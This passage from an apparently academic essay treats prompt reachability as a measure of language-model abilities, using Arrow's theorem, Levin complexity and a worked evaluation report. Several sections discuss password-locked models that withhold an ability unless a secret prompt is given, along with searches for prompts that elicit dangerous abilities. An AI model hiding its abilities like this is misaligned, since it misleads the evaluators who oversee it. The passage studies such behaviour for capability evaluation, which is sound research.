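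Perplexity is a definite number for a given reference model, but different models may rank the same prompts differently, so even an ordering by perplexity is only reliable if the model is named. Embedding distance has a zero point, but there's no reason to think that a distance of 0.4 represents twice as much difference in meaning as 0.2, so it is safest to treat embedding distance as ordinal.

### Sums, products and worst cases

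*Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs) discusses the idea that a statement is meaningful if its truth does not depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the unit of measurement. Ranking prompts by the sum of their tokens and queries fails this test. Suppose the string has 10 tokens and takes a million queries to find, while the manual has 5,000 tokens and works on the first query. The sums are 1,000,010 and 5,001, so the manual looks easier to reach. If we count queries in thousands, the sums are 1,010 and about 5,000, and the string looks easier.

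A weighted sum ranks prompts in the same order whatever the units, as long as the weight converts one unit into the other. If the unit of queries changes, the weight changes to match. The same method works for interval scales, because moving the zero adds the same amount to every prompt's total. But the order depends on the weight, which is difficult to justify. The manual is easier to reach than the string if a token counts for as much as 100 queries, but harder if it counts for as much as 300. The break-even point is about 200.

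Multiplying the measures avoids the need for a common unit. Counting queries in thousands divides every product of tokens and queries by the same factor, so the order doesn't change. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, give this robustness as one reason to prefer a weighted geometric mean, with the Human Development Index as an example. But the weights, which are now exponents, still affect the order. The plain product ranks the manual as easier to reach than the string, and cubing the token counts reverses this. Zeros are also a problem, because a prompt with no added tokens scores zero however many queries it took to find.

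Sums and products don't make sense for ordinal scales, because an order-preserving change to one measure can reverse which prompt scores higher. Judging each prompt by its hardest measure does work for ordinal scales if their levels are comparable, but someone has to decide, for instance, whether 5,000 tokens is worse than a million queries. The labels in the table are based on stipulated answers to such questions. Judged by their worst labels, the plain question is easy, the worked examples are middling and the other four prompts are hard, so this method can't distinguish the manual from the password.

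### Levin's way of adding length and time

The computer scientist Leonid Levin found a principled way to add a length to a cost. His complexity of a text is the smallest value, over all programs that print the text, of

program length in bits + log₂(running time in steps).

A program of l bits that runs for t steps scores l + log₂ t, so one extra bit adds as much to the score as doubling the running time. The two are weighted this way because someone who doesn't know which program works can run all of them at once, giving each program of l bits a share of 2⁻ˡ of the computer's time. (The shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.) A program of l bits that needs t steps then finishes after about 2ˡ × t steps in total, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is the score. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 30, and the search finishes it after about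 a billion steps. A 10-bit program that runs for 2²⁵ steps scores 35, so the search takes about 32 times as long to finish it.

One could score prompts the same way, by adding the prompt's length in bits to the logarithm of the time the model takes to answer. The score would describe a searcher who blindly tries every string of tokens. For the ten-token string, the length alone contributes 160 bits, but the search program in the example needed only a million queries, or about 20 bits, because it improved the string step by step. Levin's search can't do this, since it treats a nearly correct program like any other failure.

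Replacing the running time in Levin's formula with the number of search queries would also be a mistake. The length term already accounts for the search, so adding the queries would count the search twice.

Users don't try prompts in order of length either, so it makes more sense to replace the length with −log₂ S, where S is the population success probability. A searcher who tried randomly chosen users' first attempts would need 1/S of them on average to succeed. User probability and search effort can then both be measured in queries until a success. The table uses the figures for ordinary users from the earlier examples.

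| Prompt | How the searcher looks for it | Average queries | log₂ of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Users' first attempts | 200 | 7.6 |
| Expert manual | Users' first attempts | 100,000 | 16.6 |
| Machine-found string | Step-by-step search program | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| Password | Guessing from the word list | 8 × 10¹² | 42.9 |

The ranking is plausible, but it ignores the day someone spent writing the manual. If the users were specialists, the manual would need only about 20 queries. Levin's guarantee also doesn't apply here. His search eventually reaches every program because each gets a share of the time, but a group of users may include nobody who would ever write a particular prompt.

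### Measures as voters

Levin's method covers only length and time. There is a general argument from voting theory that no acceptable rule can combine several rankings into one. Okasha applies it to choosing between scientific theories, with criteria such as accuracy and simplicity in place of voters. Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, applies it to overall similarity between things that are alike in some respects and different in others.

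Combining reachability measures is like combining votes, with the measures as voters and the prompts as candidates. Three of the measures and three of the test prompts are enough to show the problem.

| Measure | Easiest to reach | Next | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Password (4 tokens) | String (10 tokens) | Manual (5,000 tokens) |
| Search cost | String ($100) | Manual (a day's pay, say $500) | Password ($800 million) |
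| Perplexity | Manual (about 10) | Password (2,000) | String (10,000) |

The password is easier to reach than the string on two of the three measures, the string is easier than the manual on two, and the manual is easier than the password on two. Majority rule therefore can't order the three prompts. Voting theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle, and Morreau gives a similar example with three people who each resemble you in different respects.

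Another rule gives a prompt one point for each prompt it beats on each measure. The three prompts then tie at three points each. If we add the worked examples to the list, the password and the string rise to four points while the manual stays at three, so the manual now ranks below them even though none of the three has changed.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such rule has some defect of this kind. The rule takes one ranking per measure and has to produce a complete overall ranking without circles. Arrow's conditions, translated to prompts, are:

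1. Unrestricted domain. The rule gives an overall ranking however the measures rank the prompts.
2. Weak Pareto. If one prompt is easier to reach than another on every measure, it is easier overall.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. The overall order of two prompts depends only on how the measures rank those two.
4. Non-dictatorship. No single measure always gets its way, whatever the others show.

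No rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three prompts and at least two measures. Morreau's paper adapts a short proof of this. The proof starts with every measure ranking prompt B hardest, so B is hardest overall by the Pareto condition. B then moves to the easiest place in each ranking, one measure at a time. Once the last ranking has changed, B must be easiest overall.

B can never be in the middle of the overall ranking along the way. Suppose A were easier than B overall, and B easier than C. Since B is at one end of every measure's ranking, we could make C easier than A in each one without changing how either compares with B. By independence, A would still be easier than B overall and B easier than C, so A would be easier than C. But the Pareto condition requires C to be easier than A, which is a contradiction.

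B therefore jumps from hardest to easiest in the overall ranking when a single measure, d, changes. Suppose d ranks A as easier than C, with B between them. Suppose also that the measures that changed before d rank B easiest, and those that would change after d rank it hardest. Every measure then orders A and B as it did just before the jump, when B was hardest overall, so A is easier than B. Every measure also orders B and C as it did just after the jump, when B was easiest overall, so B is easier than C. A is therefore easier than C overall, however the other measures rank A and C. A similar argument covers pairs that include B, so d is a dictator.

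Measures that do more than rank the prompts may not help. Morreau shows that interval scales lead to the same result if the overall comparison of two things depends only on their own values. If a scale gives two prompts the values 2 and 5, a change of unit and zero can turn these into 2 and 500, so the size of the gap is meaningless and only the order is left.

Measures can be even harder to combine when they use different types of scale. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem that follows from Khmelnitskaya's results in *Social welfare functions for different subgroup utility scales*. Suppose the dimensions fall into groups with ordinal, interval or ratio scales, and values can't be compared between groups. If small changes in the values can't cause sudden reversals and some other conditions like Arrow's hold, one group alone must determine every comparison. A rule for comparing prompts that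 met these conditions could use embedding distance or token counts, but not both.

### Ways out

Okasha's preferred way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, which comes from the economist Amartya Sen, is to use more information than rankings provide. Comparable scales are enough. So are separate ratio scales, as long as no value can be negative, because percentage changes are then comparable. Token counts and search effort meet this condition. A weighted product of the two satisfies Arrow's other requirements, and its exponents set how large a percentage increase in tokens offsets a given percentage fall in search effort.

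The drawback is that many rules now qualify. Okasha says that escaping Arrow's problem leads to one raised by the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists can reasonably weigh the same criteria differently. Two evaluators who agree on every measurement could still use different exponents and disagree about whether the string or the manual is easier to reach.

Hedden and Nebel go further and reject the assumption that makes mixed scales a problem. If every token count doubles, this could mean that all the prompts are twice as long, or that someone has started counting in half-tokens. The numbers are the same either way, so the theorem requires a rule to treat the two cases alike. Hedden and Nebel think a rule should ignore changes of unit but may respond to real changes. That would allow a weighted sum with a rate such as 200 queries per token, because the rate applies to tokens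 and queries, whatever numbers represent them. They show that such a rule is possible but leave the choice of rule to later work. Morreau doubts that rates of exchange exist between most kinds of similarity. They seem more plausible for prompts, since tokens, queries and writing time all cost money.

Another way to make measures comparable is to grade them all in the same words. Gaertner and Wüthrich propose this for scientific theories in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*. Any scoring that makes "hard" worse than "middling" and "middling" worse than "easy" puts the prompts in the first table in the same order when the scores are added up. The plain question comes first, then the worked examples, the prompt containing the answer, and the manual, with the string and the password tied for last.

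That result still depends on the cut-offs. Suppose the users were specialists and a prompt had to exceed 10,000 tokens to count as hard. The manual would then have three middling labels and two easy ones, while the prompt containing the answer would still have one hard, one middling and three easy. If easy, middling and hard scored 0, 1 and 1.5, the prompt containing the answer would be easier to reach, but if hard scored 3, the manual would be easier to reach.

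Arrow's theorem already applies to two measures, so using fewer helps only if a single one remains. Evaluators could reasonably drop length, perplexity and distance, which matter to reachability mainly as clues to whether users would write a prompt or a search would find it. That would leave user probability and search effort, which can be combined into one scale by counting the queries before a success. Evaluators could also put the measures in order of priority, using length only to break ties in search effort, but then a ten-token prompt that took 1,000,001 queries to find would rank as harder to reach than a 100,000-token prompt that took a million.

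The least arbitrary option is to accept a partial ordering, in which one prompt is easier to reach than another only if it is at least as easy on every measure and easier on at least one. This ranks eight of the 15 pairs in the first table. The plain question is easier to reach than all five others, the worked examples are easier than the manual, and the prompt containing the answer is easier than the string and the password. The string and the manual, for example, are not ranked against each other. Finer measurement would leave more gaps in the ranking, since the password is a few tokens shorter than the prompt containing the answer. Hedden and Nebel are sympathetic to the orthodox view that comparisons such as "more democratic than" never leave gaps, and Morreau thinks that overall similarity would be of little use with so many gaps. An evaluator who needs to compare only a few prompts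 could accept the gaps and report all five figures.

Combining measures may also not be a voting problem. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) describes a debate over whether the comparison with voting holds for scientific theories. For prompts, unrestricted domain is the most doubtful condition. With a fixed tokenizer, a given text can have only one length, so a rule need not handle cases where it has another. But Hedden and Nebel report a result by Nguyen (2019) that limits how much this helps. Even if one dimension's ranking is fixed, then for any three alternatives, either that dimension settles at least one pair or some other dimension settles all three.

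### An experiment to compare the measures

Whether the disagreements matter in practice depends on how common they are. A study could measure this as follows:

1. Choose 20 tasks and five open models, which gives 100 combinations. Keep those in which the plain question fails, and include some password-locked models, for which a working prompt certainly exists.
2. For each task, ask 300 recruits to write the prompt they would use, and estimate S from the results. If none succeeds, S is probably below 1 per cent.
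3. Run several search programs on each combination with the same budget, and record how many queries each needs to reach a fixed success rate on new problems.
4. Collect the working prompts from both sources and delete tokens until they stop working. Record the shortest length, the lowest perplexity under at least two reference models, and the smallest distance from the plain question.
5. For each pair of measures, calculate a rank correlation across the combinations.

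Kendall's tau is one such correlation. In its simplest form, it is the number of pairs of prompts that two measures rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1. The labels in the first table give −0.27 for length and perplexity and 0.40 for user probability and search cost, but those six prompts were chosen as awkward cases.

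If a search reaches its limit without finding a prompt, the effort needed is known only to exceed that limit. Dropping these cases would bias the results towards prompts that are easy to find, so the study should rank them as tied for hardest. It should also calculate the correlations separately for human-written and machine-found prompts. Otherwise, a strong correlation between perplexity and user probability might reflect only the difference between gibberish and English, and not help compare two English prompts. With 60 usable combinations, an ordinary correlation near zero would have a margin of error of about 0.25, or more if results from the same model were similar.

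A prompt's length, perplexity and distance might predict how likely users are to write it and how many queries a search needs to find it. If those predictions held up well on new tasks, evaluators could use these measures instead of recruiting hundreds of people and running a million queries.

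## Which ability claims a reachability measure can support

If any prompt at all can show what a model can do, models have some surprising abilities. Ask whether it will rain in London on this day next year. One prompt will probably make the model answer "yes" and another will make it answer "no", so one of them gets the right answer, yet nobody would say that the model can forecast the weather a year ahead. Cases like this suggest an argument for limiting which prompts count:

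1. A model can do X if there is some prompt on which it would succeed at X.
2. For almost any very short output, some prompt makes the model produce it.
3. So unless we limit the prompts that count, many claims about what models can do are trivially true.
4. A reachability threshold supplies the limit. A prompt counts only if a stated searcher or group of users would arrive at it easily enough.

### Short outputs and whole tasks

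The claim that one successful prompt is enough is false if taken literally. In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) calls the parallel view about people "possibilism", the view that someone can do a thing if they do it in at least one relevant possible situation. She objects that this leaves no room for degrees of ability, because one success satisfies the condition and further successes add nothing. The view that Harding and Sharadin attribute to most practitioners also requires reliable success, which one right answer about the rain does not show.

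The premise about short outputs goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Bhargava and colleagues' search reached fewer than half of the tokens picked at random, and each target was a single token with its own prompt. "Yes" and "no" are common tokens, so the premise probably holds for the rain example.

A single short prompt carries too little information to supply the answers to a large set of problems. Short prompts therefore make ability claims trivial when the claim is about a single answer, but not when the same prompt must work for every problem in a task.

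Long prompts can make claims about ability trivial in a different way. A model that follows instructions reliably could do any task whose complete method someone can write in the prompt. For example, it could "translate" a language it had never encountered if the prompt included a grammar and a dictionary.

A reachability threshold excludes only some of these cases. It excludes the rain prompt because today's searcher cannot tell which of the two prompts is right. It does not exclude "Whatever I ask, output 57", which a searcher with a calculator can write at once, or a manual that anyone can download, even though the manual may supply the whole method. To exclude these, evaluators have to keep the prompt fixed while the problems change, and compare the information in the prompt with the information the answers require. Those checks work without a threshold, so the argument does not show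 that claims about models need one.

### Claims about models and claims about users

One objection to using reachability is that it describes the searcher, not the model. If a newspaper prints an eliciting prompt in one town but not in another, the prompt is easier to reach in the first town, although people in both towns use the same model.

The best reply is to accept this objection and change the claim. Harding and Sharadin distinguish "the model can do X" from "these users can do X with the model". In their example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that cannot create it alone. They leave open when one kind of claim implies the other.

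In general, a model being able to do a task doesn't imply that people can do it with the model's help, or vice versa. A password-locked model can add, but people without the password can't get it to. Conversely, a model might fail at two-digit sums but always get one-digit sums right. To find 23 + 34, a user could ask it for 3 + 4 and 2 + 3, then write down 57. She can add two-digit numbers with the model's help, but she has to split up the problem and put the answer together herself.

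The distinction also affects how to compare models. HELM, a set of standard tests published by Liang and colleagues in 2022, gives every model the same prompts. Its designers acknowledge that other prompts would raise scores and might change the ranking, but regard prompts as part of users' behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that this confuses the two kinds of claim, and that a fair comparison of models' abilities uses the conditions that suit each model best. Suppose model A scores 70 per cent with the standard prompts and 95 with prompts tailored to it, while model B scores 80 and 85. A is then the more capable model, but people who write standard prompts will do better with B.

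A company can also limit what users reach. Some customer-service programs offer a fixed menu of questions, and the company's software turns each choice into a prompt, so users can reach only those prompts. Other companies use filters to block certain outputs. Harding and Sharadin say that a model behind a perfect filter keeps its general ability but lacks the ability in that deployment, much as a person who can break vases can't break one wrapped in thick bubble wrap.

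Theories that explain ability through the options available to a person have been criticized as circular. Mandelkern and colleagues rely on practically available options, which are roughly those a person could reasonably decide on. David Lewis, in notes published after his death, required that some basic action, such as raising an arm, would amount to doing the thing, and that no obstacle prevents the basic action. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, object that both accounts assume an ability to perform basic actions, which a theory of ability should explain. A reachability threshold likewise assumes that users can read, type and think of things to try. This would be a serious flaw in a theory of ability, but an evaluator measuring what users can do with a model can take their ability to type for granted.

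Kearl and Wallace also vary Lehrer's example of the red sweets. In their version, a therapist has misled a woman into thinking she has no phobia. She could reasonably decide to take a sweet, but she still can't take it. Similarly, users who have read a bad guide may be confident in a trick that doesn't work. Evaluators should therefore find out what users would write and whether it works, rather than rely on what users expect to work.

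### Where to put the threshold

Any particular cost threshold for reachability looks arbitrary. If a prompt that costs $10 to find counts as reachable, it is hard to see why one that costs $11 should not.

Jaster has a reply that applies to abilities in general. People are better or worse at things, and the context determines how good someone has to be before we say that they "can" do it. In her simplified model, a person's degree of ability is

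(m × R) + (n × A),

where R is the proportion of relevant situations in which the person does the thing at all, A is the average quality of their performances, and the context sets the weights m and n. For addition, only R matters, so n is 0. For playing the piano, both matter.

The threshold can vary with the purpose in the same way. One ordinary user in 200 would write worked examples for the model that adds only after seeing them. A school looking for a homework helper could fairly say that its pupils can't do sums with this model. But if the same share of requests produced a recipe for a poison, about 50,000 out of ten million would succeed. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point about reliability, noting that for abilities such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model does it may be a concern.

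This reply justifies different thresholds on one scale, but not the choice of scale. Length, perplexity and search cost rank prompts differently, and no rule for combining rankings avoids every defect, so a threshold on a combined score would depend on someone's choice of weights. A threshold in one named unit, such as dollars or the share of a population, is easier to defend because readers can see what it requires and substitute their own threshold.

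### An ability behind a password

A prompt that nobody would find can still be strong evidence of what a model can do. Suppose a model adds correctly only after a four-word password. The password is far too short to supply the answers. An evaluator who excluded prompts above some threshold of search effort would reject this one and wrongly conclude that the model can't add.

Fine-tuning supports the same conclusion about the model. Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model, but think that producing an ability with a little extra training is indirect evidence that the original already had it. They suggest that the computation needed could measure how hard an ability is to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a single good answer is often enough to elicit the locked model's ability, so by that measure it is easy to elicit.

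Jaster explains how someone can both have and lack an ability, depending on which facts about them we hold fixed. Having an ability requires succeeding in a sufficiently high share of the situations in which one intends to act. A healthy woman in a coma would raise her arm if she intended to. If we hold the coma fixed, there are no situations in which she intends to raise it, so she lacks the ability. If we hold only her muscles and nerves fixed, there are many such situations and she succeeds in most of them, so she has it. Similarly, the locked model can add given only its weights, but not given both its weights and the prompts that outsiders write.

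The expert manual raises the opposite problem, because specialists can reach it but it may teach the model to add. "With the manual, the model can add" is ambiguous, as Jaster's example of a runner shows. Fred lives somewhere cold, and someone says that he can run a marathon in hot weather. This may mean that he would have the ability to run a marathon if the weather were hot, or that he already has the ability to run marathons in the heat. Similarly, the model might gain the ability to add when it gets the manual, or it might already be able to add by following a manual. Success with the manual supports both readings, but neither implies that the model can add without one.

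### One easy prompt or many that work

An evaluator could measure how often the model succeeds across different ways of asking, instead of looking for the easiest prompt that works. This is closer to Jaster's definition of ability. On her "success view", someone can do a thing if and only if they do it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. A darts player's record is evidence of this proportion, but the proportion covers possible throws as well as actual ones. For things without intentions, Jaster replaces the intention with any trigger that makes the response count as a success. A toaster can toast because it responds to bread in the way its designers wanted. For a model that adds, the natural trigger is a request for a sum.

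Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, gave a similar account of dispositions such as fragility. An object is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the ways of dropping it. One of their examples is a sturdy concrete block that shatters only if it lands on a certain corner at exactly the right angle and force. The block isn't fragile. A crystal glass that breaks in all but one unusual kind of drop is fragile.

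The table applies both approaches to four models, with decoding that gives each a fixed success rate. The easiest-prompt approach requires a uniform prompt that gets nearly every sum right and costs at most $10 to find. The proportion approach requires at least half of ordinary users' requests to succeed.

| Model | Easiest prompt | Proportion of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Adds when asked plainly | Can add | Can add |
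| Adds only after worked examples | Can add | Cannot add |
| Gets 60% of sums right, however users ask | Cannot add | Can add |
| Adds only after the password | Cannot add | Cannot add |

When a model needs worked examples to show an ability, the proportion of prompts that elicit the ability is the better guide to what ordinary users will get, and the easiest prompt that elicits it is the better guide to what a determined searcher could get.

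The model that gets 60 per cent of sums right shows why evaluators should count individual answers and not just prompts. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, raises a similar problem for Manley and Wasserman. Suppose a plate has a 99 per cent chance of breaking however it is dropped. If a way of dropping it counts only when the plate would definitely break, no way counts, and their account implies that the plate isn't fragile. Replacing "would break" with "would probably break" helps, but requires two thresholds, one for the probability of breaking and one for the proportion of ways. Vetter prefers to count complete individual cases, which requires only one. The population success probability S similarly counts successful answers without first sorting prompts into those that work and those that don't.

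Any proportion also depends on how we count the cases. Jaster admits that the relevant situations are usually infinite, since even the length of someone's hair can vary continuously, and that dividing one infinite number by another gives no useful proportion. She points out that other accounts of ability and disposition have the same problem. Prompts of limited length are finite, but weighting them equally would be useless, because almost all strings of ten tokens are gibberish and any model would fail on nearly all of them. Weighting prompts by how likely users are to write them gives a definite answer, but the resulting proportion describes the model together with a group of users.

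### What a failed search shows

One uniform prompt is enough to show that a model can do a task, provided the answers pass the test for trying and a matched control. If the model answers 299 new problems in a row correctly with that prompt, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that it gets at least 99 per cent of such problems right. Failures with other prompts don't undo the result.

A list of failed prompts can't establish that a model lacks an ability. In the last step of the protocol that Harding and Sharadin propose, evaluators conclude that a model lacks the ability if it doesn't reliably succeed under any set of background conditions. Testing several sets may find one that works, but can't rule out success under an untested set. A failed search therefore supports only the claim that this program, with this access to the model, found no working prompt within this budget.

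How much a failure counts against the ability depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. An evaluator can estimate this by running the search on models in which someone has planted a working prompt. Suppose the program finds it in 80 per cent of them, and the evaluator initially gave even odds that the model under test has one. After a failed search, the probability falls to

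(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 1/6.

If the program found 5 per cent of the planted prompts, the probability would fall only from 50 to 49 per cent. Planted prompts may also be easier to find than natural ones, which would make a failure weaker evidence than these figures indicate.

Access to a model's probabilities matters because a model can fail a test that uses prompts and pass one that uses probabilities. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) discusses testing a model's grasp of grammar by asking it to judge a sentence or by comparing the probabilities it gives to correct and incorrect sentences. In earlier studies, probabilities gave better results for smaller models, while prompting improved as models grew. The paper says this is expected if judging sentences is an additional task that small models do poorly. It also suggests that the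 two methods may test different things, roughly comprehension and production, so a full assessment needs both. A small model might therefore give the wrong answer when asked whether 23 + 34 = 57 is true but still give "23 + 34 = 57" a higher probability than "23 + 34 = 58", which a searcher who sees only text would miss.

A reachability measure can support negative claims about users as well as positive ones. If none of 300 randomly chosen users gets a right answer, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 users in that population would succeed at a first attempt. This result doesn't cover people who keep trying.

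No search can prove that nobody can elicit a dangerous ability from a model, which is the claim people most want. An evaluator can instead search with a larger budget and better access than the expected attackers have. If this search fails, that is fairly good evidence that those attackers would fail too, provided that they use similar methods and nobody gives them the prompt.

### A worked report

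The report below uses an invented model and invented figures. The task is to add two two-digit numbers, and the model fails when asked the plain question. Decoding is greedy, each query costs a hundredth of a cent, and the evaluator records the model's version and the date.

| Entry | What the evaluator found | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Population: ordinary users | 300 chatbot users each wrote one prompt, and 3 got the right sum | Between about 0.2 and 3% of such users would succeed at the first attempt |
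| Population: specialists | 40 people who build teaching software did the same, and 18 succeeded | Between about 30 and 60% of such specialists would succeed at the first attempt |
| Access | Text replies only, with no probabilities or weights | The results apply to people who use the model this way, not to anyone who can fine-tune it |
| Budget | A program with 20,000 queries ($2) found three worked examples that work after 1,200 queries | Someone with this program could find a working prompt for about 12 cents |
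| Success rate | With those examples fixed, the model got 985 of 1,000 new sums right, and 194 of 200 when the question was reworded | The model can add two-digit numbers when these examples come first |
| Matched control: random answers | The same search matched 4 of 50 random answers, compared with 49 of 50 correct ones | The search did not supply the answers |
| Matched control: no model | 291 of the 300 ordinary users got the sum right by hand | These users gain nothing from the model on this task |
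| Failed search | 20,000 more queries found no working prompt of ten tokens or fewer, though the program found planted ones in 12 of 15 other models | This program did not find a short prompt within this budget |

The success rate supports a claim about the model, and the two population entries support claims about users. The evaluator can say that the model can add when given the examples, and that about one ordinary user in 100 would get it to add on the first attempt. The evaluator can't say that the model is unable to add without examples, because the failed search covered only short prompts and may have missed one that works.

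The user claim matters little here because almost everyone can add by hand, without the model. In a test of whether a model helps people make a dangerous chemical, the comparison with people working without the model might be the most important part of the report.
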